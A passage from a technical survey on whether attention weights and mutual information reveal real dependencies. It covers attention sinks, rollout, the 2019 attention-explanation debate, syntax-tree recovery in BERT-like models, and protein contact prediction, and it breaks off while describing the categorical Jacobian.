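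Removing a sink can therefore do great damage even if its value vector is close to zero. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a sink with a value of zero and the remaining 20% to other tokens. Without the sink, the same scores give the other tokens weights five times as large, so the head's output becomes five times as long. In one model trained with the beginning token always in first place, removing that token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Xiao and colleagues met the same problem when they discarded old tokens to save memory. Predictions collapsed once the first few tokens were gone, and keeping four of them fixed this.

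So whether a sink has influence depends on the intervention. Deleting a sink at the first position ruins the predictions because the sink absorbs attention, but changing its content may have very little effect. Linking that position to every other one would therefore describe the dependencies in the text poorly.

Some researchers think that sinks also store information for later use. In a text model that reads from left to right, the first position can't store information about the rest of the text because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never updates it with information from other tokens. A sink at a later position can receive information from earlier tokens. For models that combine images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that sinks carry global information that affects the output. In diffusion language models, sinks change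 position from one step to the next, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026).

A sink's contribution can be uninformative even when its vector is not short. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the combined contribution of the sinks in a head is nearly the same vector at every position that attends to them. It therefore acts like a constant that the model adds to each of these positions, and we can learn little from it about how the tokens depend on each other.

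### Position, distance and repetition

Each position's attention weights must sum to 1, which distorts attention maps even without a sink. With a causal mask, position 1 can attend only to itself, position 2 to two positions, and position 10 to ten. If all scores are equal, the first of ten positions receives 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 units of attention in total, and the last receives 0.1. Averaging over such a map would make early tokens look the most important, although the head weights all available positions equally.

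Some transformers also favour nearby tokens by design. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the token's distance. With a penalty of 0.1 per position, a token 21 places back gets e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times the weight of an equally good match one place back. A nearby token may therefore receive a large weight mainly because it is near.

A word can also receive much attention and have little influence because it is repeated. Suppose a text contains the same decisive word four times, and a head gives each copy a weight of 0.25. If the copies have the same value vector, removing one raises the weights of the other three to 0.33 and leaves the head's output unchanged. Each copy therefore receives a quarter of the attention but has no influence on its own, although removing all four could change the prediction.

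### Mixing between layers

After the first layer, a position can hold information from other tokens as well as its own. Suppose that in layer 1, position 2 combines equal parts of tokens 1 and 2, while position 3 attends only to itself. If position 3 then attends only to position 2 in layer 2, half of what it receives comes from token 1 and half from token 2, even though position 2 has an attention weight of 1.

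Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT. They calculated how sensitive the vector at each position was to small changes in each input token, and converted these sensitivities into shares. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions. Nearby tokens generally contributed most, but distant ones contributed more in the later layers.

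A learned linear map could still pick out the token a position had started with, from among those in the same sentence, for 93% of positions in the last layer. This gives some support to Rohekar and colleagues' assumption that each output vector identifies its token. But a vector can identify its token and still consist mostly of information from other tokens, so an attention weight on that vector does not measure dependence on that token alone.

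### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for mixing by following attention back through all the layers. Their first method, attention rollout, has three steps:

1. Average the attention matrices of all the heads in a layer to get one matrix W.
2. Replace W with A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. This accounts for the fact that each position also keeps its old vector.
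3. Multiply the matrices of successive layers.

In a chain of three positions where each attends to the one before it and the first attends to itself, the last row of A is (0, 0.5, 0.5). After two layers, the last row of the product is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Position 3 never attended to token 1 directly, but it now has a link of 0.25 to it, which is the product of the weights along the path through position 2.

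Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each token. The path from token 1 has a capacity of 0.5 at each step, so the flow is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word symbol and recorded how much the prediction changed. The table shows the average rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores.

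| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow were much better than raw attention in the last layer. But raw attention in the first layer, before any mixing, did about as well as either method in the last layer. The improvement was also very small in DistilBERT, a pretrained model tested on film reviews, where the last layer's correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

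Rollout accounts for indirect paths but not for the length of value vectors, so it can make sinks look even more important. Suppose that in every layer each position gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to itself. To account for the old vector that each layer carries forward, rollout averages the 20% with 100%, so each position keeps 60% of its own token per layer. After six layers it keeps 0.6⁶ = 4.7%, and rollout assigns the other 95.3% to the first token, even if that token's value vector is zero.

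A theorem by Barbero and colleagues helps explain what we can infer from rollout. It bounds the sensitivity of one position to another by a constant times the sum, over all paths between them, of the product of the attention weights along each path. If this sum is small enough, the influence must be small, but a large sum doesn't guarantee a large influence. The constant can also be large in a deep model. The theorem treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out the effect a token has by changing where other positions attend. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets rollout as a summary of how attention passes information on, not as the exact path of the hidden states.

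Abnar and Zuidema warned that attention rollout and attention flow would favour early tokens in generative models because of the causal mask, and would need to account for how many positions each token can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to these models and compared it with a method that manipulates attention and observes the effect on the output. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23.1%, against 73.7% for the manipulation method. Rollout does not use the model's output probabilities, which probably put it at a disadvantage in this test.

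### Different weights with the same output

If two positions have the same value vector, a head can split its weight between them in any way without changing its output. Different weights can also give the same output when all the values differ. Suppose three positions have the scalar values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) both give an output of 1. The attention map shows a strong link to the middle position in the first case and to both ends in the second, but later layers receive the same output from the head.

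Brunner and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a sequence is long enough. Let the rows of a matrix T be the transformed vectors f(xⱼ). We can add a vector ã to a row of attention weights without changing the output if

$$\tilde a\,T=0\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_j\tilde a_j=0.$$

The second condition keeps the sum of the weights at 1. The rank of T is at most the length d of the value vectors, so a sequence of n tokens has at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change. Since softmax weights are all positive, a small enough step in any of these directions leaves them positive. In the example, n = 3 and d = 1, and the only direction is (1, −2, 1). BERT's value vectors have length 64, so a sequence of 128 tokens has at least 63 such directions. But if one weight is almost 1 and the rest are almost 0, the weights may be able to change only very slightly in these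 directions.

Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. It keeps only the part perpendicular to every vector ã with ãT = 0. In the example, effective attention is (0, 0.2, 0.4) for both sets of weights, which gives the right output but no longer sums to 1. In BERT, effective attention removed the peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which agrees with the finding that these tokens have short vectors.

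Being unique doesn't make effective attention a better measure of dependencies. In the example, it ranks position 3 above position 2 even if 90% of the head's attention is on position 2. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof does not account for how the model computes the weights from queries and keys. This may prevent the model from producing the alternative weights. Suppose the keys in the example are also the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. For a query q, the weights are then proportional to 1, e^q and e^(2q), and the output is 1 only when q = 0, which gives equal weights. Whether the weights are unique therefore depends on the number of dimensions in the keys as well as in the values.

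The proof also doesn't show that the attention weights a model used are arbitrary, because the model did compute its output with those weights, even if others would have given the same result.

### The 2019 debate

Researchers argued about this before the proof, mainly about models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. People often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if this practice were valid, attention should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

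"Attention is not Explanation" tested the first condition on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It measured how sensitive the prediction was to each word while holding the attention weights fixed. It then compared the ranking of words by sensitivity with their ranking by attention, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With a recurrent network that reads in both directions, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Removing words one at a time gave similar results. The difference between the encoders suggests that mixing information between words was a large part of the problem.

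For the second condition, they shuffled the weights of trained models and found that the predictions often hardly changed. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in classification, and the difference they found was often nearly the largest possible. In one negative film review, the original attention was on "waste" and the alternative was on "was", but the prediction was the same. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when a model correctly relied on a few telling words to detect diabetes in hospital records.

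Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention identifies the hidden states that matter to the rest of the model. They removed states by setting their attention weights to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Removing the state with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84–90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision of models that attend to whole sentences.

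They then removed states in order of attention until the decision changed, and compared this with an order based on gradients. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Attention did much better in models without an encoder, performing about as well as the gradient order or better. This again suggests that mixing is a cause, since a recurrent network can spread the evidence from one word over many hidden states.

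Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on correlation but disputed the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any model would produce them. This left many possible weights to choose from, because an average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is one number. The weights can therefore change in 177 directions while that number and their sum stay fixed.

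Their reply included four tests. They first replaced attention with equal weights, which barely lowered accuracy on some datasets. On one news dataset, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset is of little use for testing whether attention explains predictions. Next, they retrained models from different random starting points and found that this alone made the attention weights vary a lot on some datasets. They also trained new models to match the original model's predictions with different attention weights. This was possible, but the weights could not differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found.

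The remaining test uses the attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights are larger on useful words, they should help this model too. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
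| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best or almost the best on all four datasets, while the alternative weights were usually much worse. For diabetes, the comparison is somewhat unfair because the model that produced the alternative weights had become less accurate. For the film reviews, the model had not become less accurate, and the gap was also large.

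The three papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention can pick out words that are informative about the label in the data, while Serrano and Smith tested which hidden states a trained model needs for its decision. A model can attend to informative words without needing them if it has enough evidence elsewhere to reach the same answer.

Jain and Wallace required an explanation to be exclusive, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter said that attention may provide one explanation among several. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did. Their retrained models made similar predictions with different attention, which is a reason for caution about treating attention as a faithful explanation.

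### Later tests and larger models

Later papers confirmed the role of mixing by reducing it. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) trained recurrent networks to keep their hidden states more distinct. Removing states in order of attention then changed decisions much sooner, and shuffling the attention weights had a larger effect. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) tied hidden states more closely to their own words, which generally made it harder to find different attention weights that gave the same predictions. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention agreed better with the importance of hidden states than with that of input words.

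How much attention can change without changing a model's predictions also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained models with different attention but similar predictions for classification, but the same method failed for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Results from binary classifiers may therefore exaggerate how freely attention can vary in general.

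Sinks make some of these tests harder to interpret in large language models. Suppose again that a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a sink with a value of zero, and 0.2 to a token with a value of 1. Its output is 0.2. Swapping the weights raises the output to 0.8, so a shuffling test would show that the weights matter, although the position with the largest weight contributes nothing. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weight, as Serrano and Smith did, raises the output to 1 and makes the sink look like the most important position. Setting the sink's weight to zero without rescaling leaves the output at 0.2, which shows that the sink's value contributes nothing.

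## Do the recovered links match grammar?

Linguists have annotated the grammatical links in large collections of sentences, so recovered links can be checked against theirs. Links recovered from mutual information match these annotations much more often than random links do, but at best slightly more often than links between neighbouring words. Some attention heads follow a single grammatical relation closely, although models may not rely on them. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced four such heads in a small language model to attend to the wrong noun, but the model's predictions still mostly fitted the right one.

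### Dependency trees

In a dependency tree, every word except the root depends on exactly one other word, its parent, so a sentence of n words has n − 1 links. (Linguists call the parent the head, a term unrelated to attention heads.) In "The woman saw the green car", the root is "saw". Its subject "woman" and its object "car" depend on it, the first "the" depends on "woman", and the second "the" and "green" depend on "car".

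Researchers usually turn a table of scores into a tree by adding the two scores for each pair of words and finding the spanning tree with the largest total. Chow and Liu also chose the tree with the largest total, but they looked for one tree that fits all samples, whereas here each sentence gets its own. Many papers also forbid links that cross when drawn above the sentence, because grammatical links rarely cross.

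The usual measure is the unlabelled undirected attachment score (UUAS), the share of annotated links that also appear in the recovered tree, ignoring their direction and type. In the example, a method that links each word to the next finds three of the five links and misses the two that join "car" to "saw" and to "the". It scores 60% without using any information about the words.

### The baseline of adjacent words

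Linking each word to the next is a hard method to beat. Hoover and colleagues tested it on 1,700 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. It scored 49%, because 49% of the grammatical links in those sentences join neighbours. Random trees without crossing links scored 22%. A method that scores 45% is therefore far better than chance, but a preference for nearby words could explain its whole advantage.

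The distance between words also affects probe accuracy in current models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained probes, small models that predict grammatical links, on five large language models. Accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of separation, then levelled off. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a baseline that predicts the distance between two words in the syntax tree using only their distance in the sentence.

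Grammar still has an effect apart from word distance. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020) found that two words' influence on each other in a recurrent network depended mainly on how close they were. Among pairs equally far apart in the sentence, though, influence was generally weaker between words further apart in the syntax tree.

### Do grammatically linked words share more information?

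Yuret (1998), in *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction*, assumed that words with high mutual information are likely to have a grammatical link. In a corpus of mostly news, "Northern" carries 12.6 bits by itself but only 1.48 bits once "Ireland" is known, so the pair has a PMI of 11.12 bits.

Futrell, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Syntactic dependencies correspond to word pairs with high mutual information*, used an automatic parser to find grammatical links in 320 million tokens of English web text. Linked pairs of words had higher MI than unlinked pairs with the same distance and order, so nearness could not explain the difference.

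The estimates for individual words were too high even with this much data. When Futrell and colleagues shuffled the pairs, which should leave no MI, they still measured 0.47 bits. They therefore repeated the test with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and with 300 clusters of similar words. The shuffled estimates then fell to nearly zero, and linked pairs still had higher MI at every distance tested.

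Futrell and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the links with the most MI might match grammar. As in the Chow-Liu algorithm, these links give the best approximation of the true distribution, and they propose that linguists implicitly look for this approximation when drawing trees. The proof that the approximation is best doesn't establish that linguists look for it, and linguists also want their trees to show how to interpret a sentence.

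A higher average MI between linked words isn't enough to recover the tree of a particular sentence. A sentence of 24 words has 276 pairs, of which only 23 are grammatical links. If just 10% of the other 253 pairs score higher than a typical link, those pairs outnumber the true links.

### Trees from a model's predictions

Hoover and colleagues built trees from contextual PMI, which compares a model's probability for a word when another word is visible and when that other word is masked. The table shows the percentage of annotated links that these trees recovered. Word2Vec gives each word one fixed vector, so its estimate of PMI ignores the sentence.

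| Method | All links | Neighbours | Longer links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 22 | 34 | 10 |
| Adjacent words | 49 | 100 | 0 |
| Word2Vec | 39 | 59 | 19 |
| BERT large | 47 | 81 | 13 |
| DistilBERT | 48 | 72 | 24 |
| XLNet base | 45 | 66 | 25 |

Context clearly helps, but no model beats the adjacent-word baseline. BERT large gets most of its score from links between neighbouring words and finds longer links hardly more often than a random tree does. XLNet scores slightly lower overall but finds almost twice as many of the longer links. Hoover and colleagues suggest this is because XLNet learns to predict words in random orders, so it can't rely as much on neighbours.

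They also tested a multilingual version of BERT on the same 1,000 sentences in 20 languages. Its score ranged from 4 points above the baseline in German to 14 points below it in Japanese and Thai.

Zhang and Hashimoto instead used conditional MI, which averages over the words that could fill the two positions. They tested it with BERT base on 389 *Wall Street Journal* sentences of up to ten words, and on 200 sentences with an average of 24 words.

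| Method | Short sentences | Longer sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 28.5% | 9.1% |
| PMI without context | 33.9% | 28.1% |
| Conditional PMI | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| Adjacent words | 54.1% | 47.7% |
| Klein and Manning's parser | 55.9% | 48.8% |
| Conditional MI | 58.7% | 50.6% |

Klein and Manning's parser, from 2004, learns a grammar from parts of speech without seeing annotated trees.

The two papers agree where they measured the same thing. On the short sentences, Hoover and colleagues scored 51% with BERT base and contextual PMI, and Zhang and Hashimoto scored 52.4%, both just below the baseline. Only Zhang and Hashimoto calculated the average, which raised the score about six points, to above the baseline. They conclude that a good measure of statistical dependence corresponds closely to grammar. Hoover and colleagues conclude that statistical dependence predicts grammar poorly,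 and they are less optimistic about parsing sentences this way.

The lead over linking adjacent words is small, at less than one extra correct link per sentence on the longer sentences. Zhang and Hashimoto's error ranges cover repeated runs but not the choice of sentences. Their lead over Klein and Manning's parser is also uncertain, because they retrained the parser themselves. Hoover and colleagues cite an original score of 63.7% for the parser on short sentences from the same newspaper, although the two test sets were not identical.

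Still, conditional MI finds some links that the baseline misses. In a larger sample of 5,000 sentences, it found 34% of the links between passive verbs and their subjects, while linking neighbours found less than 1%. For words joined by "and" or "or", such as "cats" and "dogs" in "cats and dogs", it found 43% against 8%. It did worse than the baseline on links that nearly always join neighbours, such as the one within "5 million" (51% against 93%). So Zhang and Hashimoto are right that the measure detects some grammar beyond nearness. But about half of its links in ordinary sentences are wrong, which is far too many for a parser.

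### Attention heads that follow one relation

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of the 144 attention heads in BERT base as a simple parser that links each word to the other word it attends to most. The best head found 34.5% of all grammatical links, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word as the parent. A link counted only if its direction was right, so these scores are lower than undirected scores would be.

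Individual heads did much better on specific relations. The table compares the best head for each relation with conditional MI. The first two columns of results come from Zhang and Hashimoto and the last two from Clark and colleagues, who used different sentences from the same newspaper. "Fixed distance" means always choosing the word a set number of places away, using the distance that works best for each relation.

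| Relation | Conditional MI | Adjacent words | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object ("saw the car") | 59.0% | 30.3% | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessor ("their nests") | 58.6% | 41.0% | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object of a preposition ("in the car") | 48.7% | 40.8% | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Clause as object ("said she left") | 20.9% | 4.2% | 48.8% | 12.4% |
| Subject ("the woman saw") | 55.9% | 48.7% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
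| Noun before a noun ("stock market") | 73.0% | 77.9% | 70.4% | 70.2% |

The attention heads were tested on an easier task. Clark and colleagues used annotated parses to find the best head for each relation, whereas conditional MI was used to build one tree for the whole sentence without annotations. Someone who didn't already know the grammar wouldn't know which head to read for which pair of words.

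Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, found similar specialists among the 384 heads of BERT large. The best head for direct objects found 86.4% of them, while guessing the word a fixed distance away found 40.5%. In a BERT model with random weights, the best head found only 12.9%, so choosing the best of many heads can't explain the result. But the best head for adjectives was only slightly better than the fixed-distance guess (84.0% against 78.7%). RoBERTa does better than BERT on many language tasks, but its specialists were less accurate, and its best head for direct objects found 69.3% of them.

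Htut and colleagues also built a spanning tree from each head's attention weights. Even the best trees were not much better than linking each word to the next, although the method was given each sentence's correct root. A head that finds objects need not also put its largest weights on determiners or subjects.

Combining heads works better. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier to weight all the heads according to the two words being compared. For "the" and "cat", for example, it could rely on the head that finds determiners. The classifier identified the correct parent for 77% of words. BERT's attention maps therefore contain much of the tree between them, but the classifier had to be trained on annotated parses to extract it.

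Attention maps may also understate what a model can do with grammar. Large language models can write out a parse when asked, and *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* (2025) improved their accuracy by having them label parts of speech before choosing each word's parent and relation.

### Does the model use these heads?

Heads that match grammatical links appear suddenly during training. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tracked them in Pythia and GPT-2 models by finding the best head for each relation at successive points in training. The heads' match with grammar rose sharply before the models improved on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge. This order suggests that the heads help models learn grammar, but another change could have caused both.

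Timkey and Linzen directly tested the influence of four heads in the fully trained GPT-2 small that earlier work had found to attend from verbs to their subjects. The test sentences contained a second noun, as in "The woman by the window is", where "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window. At the verb, they let the four heads attend only to the wrong noun. They then measured the model's preference between the two continuations on a scale where 1 is its preference after "The woman is" and 0 is its preference after "The window is".

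The average was 0.94 without the intervention and 0.72 with it. If the four heads alone determined the subject, the average should have fallen below 0.5. The heads have some influence, but it isn't clear that they matter more than others. Timkey and Linzen repeatedly compared them with random sets of four other heads. On the two-word measure, the random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of comparisons, which is above the 5% cutoff for significance. On a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, which is below the cutoff.

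One likely explanation is redundancy. All four heads are in the first seven of the model's twelve layers, so later heads can still retrieve the subject. The test covered only 48 sentences of one type and a model from 2019, but *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found something similar in EuroLLM 1.7B. Many heads in that model attended strongly to words that help translate an ambiguous word. Raising that attention to 0.99 didn't improve the translations, and the heads that the paper examined more closely were not crucial for resolving the ambiguity.

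### What a mismatch can mean

A recovered link may differ from the annotated one because the estimate is poor. Switching from PMI to conditional MI improved the match with the same model and sentences, so part of the mismatch comes from the measure. Hoover and colleagues found little sign that better language models would remove the rest. The match was no better on sentences that the models predicted well. When they trained BERT from scratch, the match peaked after 100,000 steps, although the model's predictions kept improving until about a million. A recurrent network that also learned to reconstruct parse trees scored 45%, against 44% for one that didn't. But these results all concern PMI for the actual words, which is noisy even when a model's probabilities are perfect. A better model might help more with conditional MI.

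Other mismatches would remain even with perfect estimates. In one of Zhang and Hashimoto's sentences, the annotated tree links "or" to the preceding noun, "apathy", while conditional MI links it to "either". Once we see "either", "or" is almost certain, so "apathy" adds hardly any information about it. In general, a word that is easy to predict from the rest of the sentence has little conditional MI with any single word, but a dependency tree must still attach it somewhere.

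Some links also depend on the annotation scheme. In "sat in the garden", one common scheme links "sat" to "in" and "in" to "garden", while another links both "sat" and "in" to "garden". Only the first links the adjacent words "sat" and "in". This may partly explain why the adjacent-word baseline scores 49% on the *Wall Street Journal* sentences, which use the first scheme, but 42% on the English part of the 20-language collection, which uses the second. Clark and colleagues found an attention head that links the "'s" after a possessor to the noun for the thing possessed. The annotation links the possessor itself to that noun, but they counted the head's link as correct.

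A dependency tree also leaves out real dependencies. In "The woman wants to leave", the woman is the one who would leave, but a tree that makes "woman" the subject of "wants" can't also link it to "leave". Dependency trees also don't show which earlier words a pronoun refers to. One of BERT's heads linked to a correct earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a simple rule-based system. Most of those links would count as errors if scored against a dependency tree.

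## Do the recovered links match contacts in proteins and pairings in DNA and RNA?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a sequence of letters, one for each of the 20 common amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that brings together positions far apart in the sequence. Two positions are in contact if they are within about 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein. When a mutation changes the amino acid at one of them, the protein often keeps its shape only if the other changes to match. As the protein evolves, the letters at the two positions therefore come to depend on each other.

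Proteins are a stronger test than grammar because laboratories can measure a protein's shape, so the right answer doesn't depend on an annotation scheme. Researchers can also score only long-range contacts, between positions at least 24 places apart in the chain, so that guessing neighbours gives no advantage. Random guesses rarely succeed, since only 1.3% of all pairs were in contact in the proteins studied in *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020).

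### Mutual information between columns

We need many versions of the same protein to estimate mutual information by counting. A multiple sequence alignment lists these related proteins in rows, with gaps so that matching positions share a column. We can then compute the mutual information between any two columns.

High MI between two columns is a poor guide to contacts, partly because the dependence can be indirect. If position 10 touches position 50, and position 50 touches position 90, then positions 10 and 90 may depend on each other without touching.

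Shared ancestry causes a different error. Suppose half the proteins descend from an ancestor with the letters A and D at two positions, the other half descend from one with G and K, and neither position has changed since. The two positions have 1 bit of mutual information, but all of it comes from a single split in the family tree. Ancestry acts like the hidden topic in the earlier example, and adding more proteins from the same two branches wouldn't correct the error.

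Ancestry tends to raise the scores of many pairs at once, and columns with more varied letters also tend to have higher MI. In 2008, Dunn, Wahl and Gloor introduced the average product correction (APC), which estimates this background from the table of scores itself:

$$S^{\text{APC}}_{ij}=S_{ij}-\frac{\bar S_i\,\bar S_j}{\bar S}$$

Here S̄ᵢ is the average score of position i with all the others, and S̄ is the average of the whole table. Suppose S̄ is 0.1 bits. Two positions that average 0.2 and 0.15 have an expected score of 0.3, so a score of 0.35 leaves 0.05 after the correction. Two positions that average 0.05 each have an expected score of 0.025, so a score of 0.2 leaves 0.175, and this pair now ranks higher. The correction doesn't remove indirect links, because those links affect particular pairs.

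### Direct coupling analysis

Direct coupling analysis removes indirect links by fitting a Potts model, a Markov random field with only pairwise terms, to the alignment:

$$P(x)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\Big)$$

The number hᵢ(a) reflects how common letter a is at position i. The coupling Wᵢⱼ(a,b) raises or lowers the probability of having a at i and b at j, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two positions have no link if all the couplings between them are zero. In the three-position chain, the coupling between neighbours favours agreement by a factor of 9, and the coupling between the ends is exactly zero.

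Conditional MI given all other positions would also remove the indirect link, but, as with sentences, counting can't estimate it. The Potts model avoids this by assuming that the effects of different positions add up:

$$P(x_i=a\mid\text{rest})\propto\exp\Big(h_i(a)+\sum_{j\ne i}W_{ij}(a,x_j)\Big)$$

The model couples positions only in pairs, so it can't represent an exclusive-or among three positions. Computing its normalising constant, Z, would require a sum over all 20ᴸ sequences of length L. Programs usually avoid this sum by maximising the pseudolikelihood, which is the product of each position's conditional probability given the others. A protein of 100 positions still has 4,950 pairs with 400 couplings each, or almost two million numbers, so programs also penalise large couplings.

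To get one score per pair, we take the square root of the sum of its 400 squared couplings (the Frobenius norm) and apply the APC. The usual measure of success is the precision of the top L pairs, the share of the L highest-scoring pairs that are real contacts. Some papers use the top L/2, which generally gives higher precision.

### Attention heads that find contacts

A protein language model is usually a masked language model trained on millions of unaligned proteins. It receives no information about their shapes. Vig and colleagues examined five such models and measured the share of attention weights above 0.3 that joined positions in contact. In each model's best head, this share was between 44.5% and 63.2%. These heads were in the deepest layers, so mixing between layers hadn't hidden the contacts.

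A head needed only 100 strong weights across 5,000 proteins to be included, so one with a high share may still miss most contacts. Other heads in the same models followed other features, such as binding sites, where the protein attaches to other molecules. These sites received 49% of one head's strong weights. Reading that head's map as a contact map would suggest contacts between positions that need not touch. Vig and colleagues describe their analysis as purely associative.

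In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) built a contact predictor from attention. They took the attention map of each of the 660 heads in ESM-1b, a model with 650 million parameters, made it symmetric and applied the APC. They then fitted a logistic regression on 20 proteins of known structure to weight the heads, with a penalty that left 102 heads in use. The table shows precision for long-range contacts in 14,842 other proteins, including results for Gremlin, a program that fits Potts models.

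| Method | Precision of top L |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, sequences from ESM-1b's training data | 31.3% |
| Gremlin, larger alignments | 39.3% |
| ESM-1b, one head | 29.3% |
| ESM-1b, average of ten heads | 38.5% |
| ESM-1b, regression trained on one protein | 39.2% |
| ESM-1b, regression trained on 20 proteins | 41.1% |

Attention in the language model ESM-1b did much better than Gremlin, a Potts model, when both had the same sequences. One likely reason is that ESM-1b can share what it learns across protein families, while Gremlin fits each family separately. When Gremlin had larger alignments, ESM-1b did better on only 55% of proteins.

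The regression makes the recovered graph partly supervised. It needs very few training proteins, but when there is only one, precision depends on which protein is used. Across 100 regressions, each trained on a different protein, precision averaged 35.6%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Rao and colleagues also replaced the known contacts with the strongest links from 20 Potts models and still reached 39.9%. The labels that identify useful heads therefore have to come from outside the attention maps, but Potts models can supply them instead of laboratory measurements.

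The precision of the protein models' predicted contacts rose linearly as their prediction error fell during training, whereas BERT's match with grammar peaked early. Some apparent errors were probably real dependencies. In one case, the model linked positions that touch across two copies of the same protein, contacts that a map of a single copy leaves out.

### How attention resembles a Potts model

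Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention*, connect the two methods through a simplified layer called factored attention. Its attention weights depend only on positions, and its values depend only on letters. The layer's score for letter a at position i is

$$\sum_j\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\,V^h(a,x_j),$$

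where Vʰ is a table that head h uses for every pair of positions. This has the same form as the sum of couplings in the Potts model, with

$$W_{ij}(a,b)=\sum_h\alpha^h_{ij}\,V^h(a,b).$$

For example, one attention head could hold a table for the attraction between opposite electrical charges, and its attention weights would record which positions attract each other this way. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that factored attention recovers a Potts model in a limiting case.

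The formula also shows why an attention weight alone isn't a coupling. A large weight multiplied by a table of small numbers gives a weak coupling, just as a large weight on a short value vector has little effect. An ordinary protein model differs more from the Potts model because its attention weights depend on the letters in the sequence and each layer feeds into the next.

### Mutating every position

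Couplings can also be measured by perturbing a trained model, which avoids choosing heads. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, call their method the categorical Jacobian. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original protein and record its scores (before the softmax) for every letter at every position.
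2. Change position i to letter a, run the model again, and record how much the score for each letter b at each position j changes.
3. Repeat this for every position and letter, which gives a table J(i,a,j,b).
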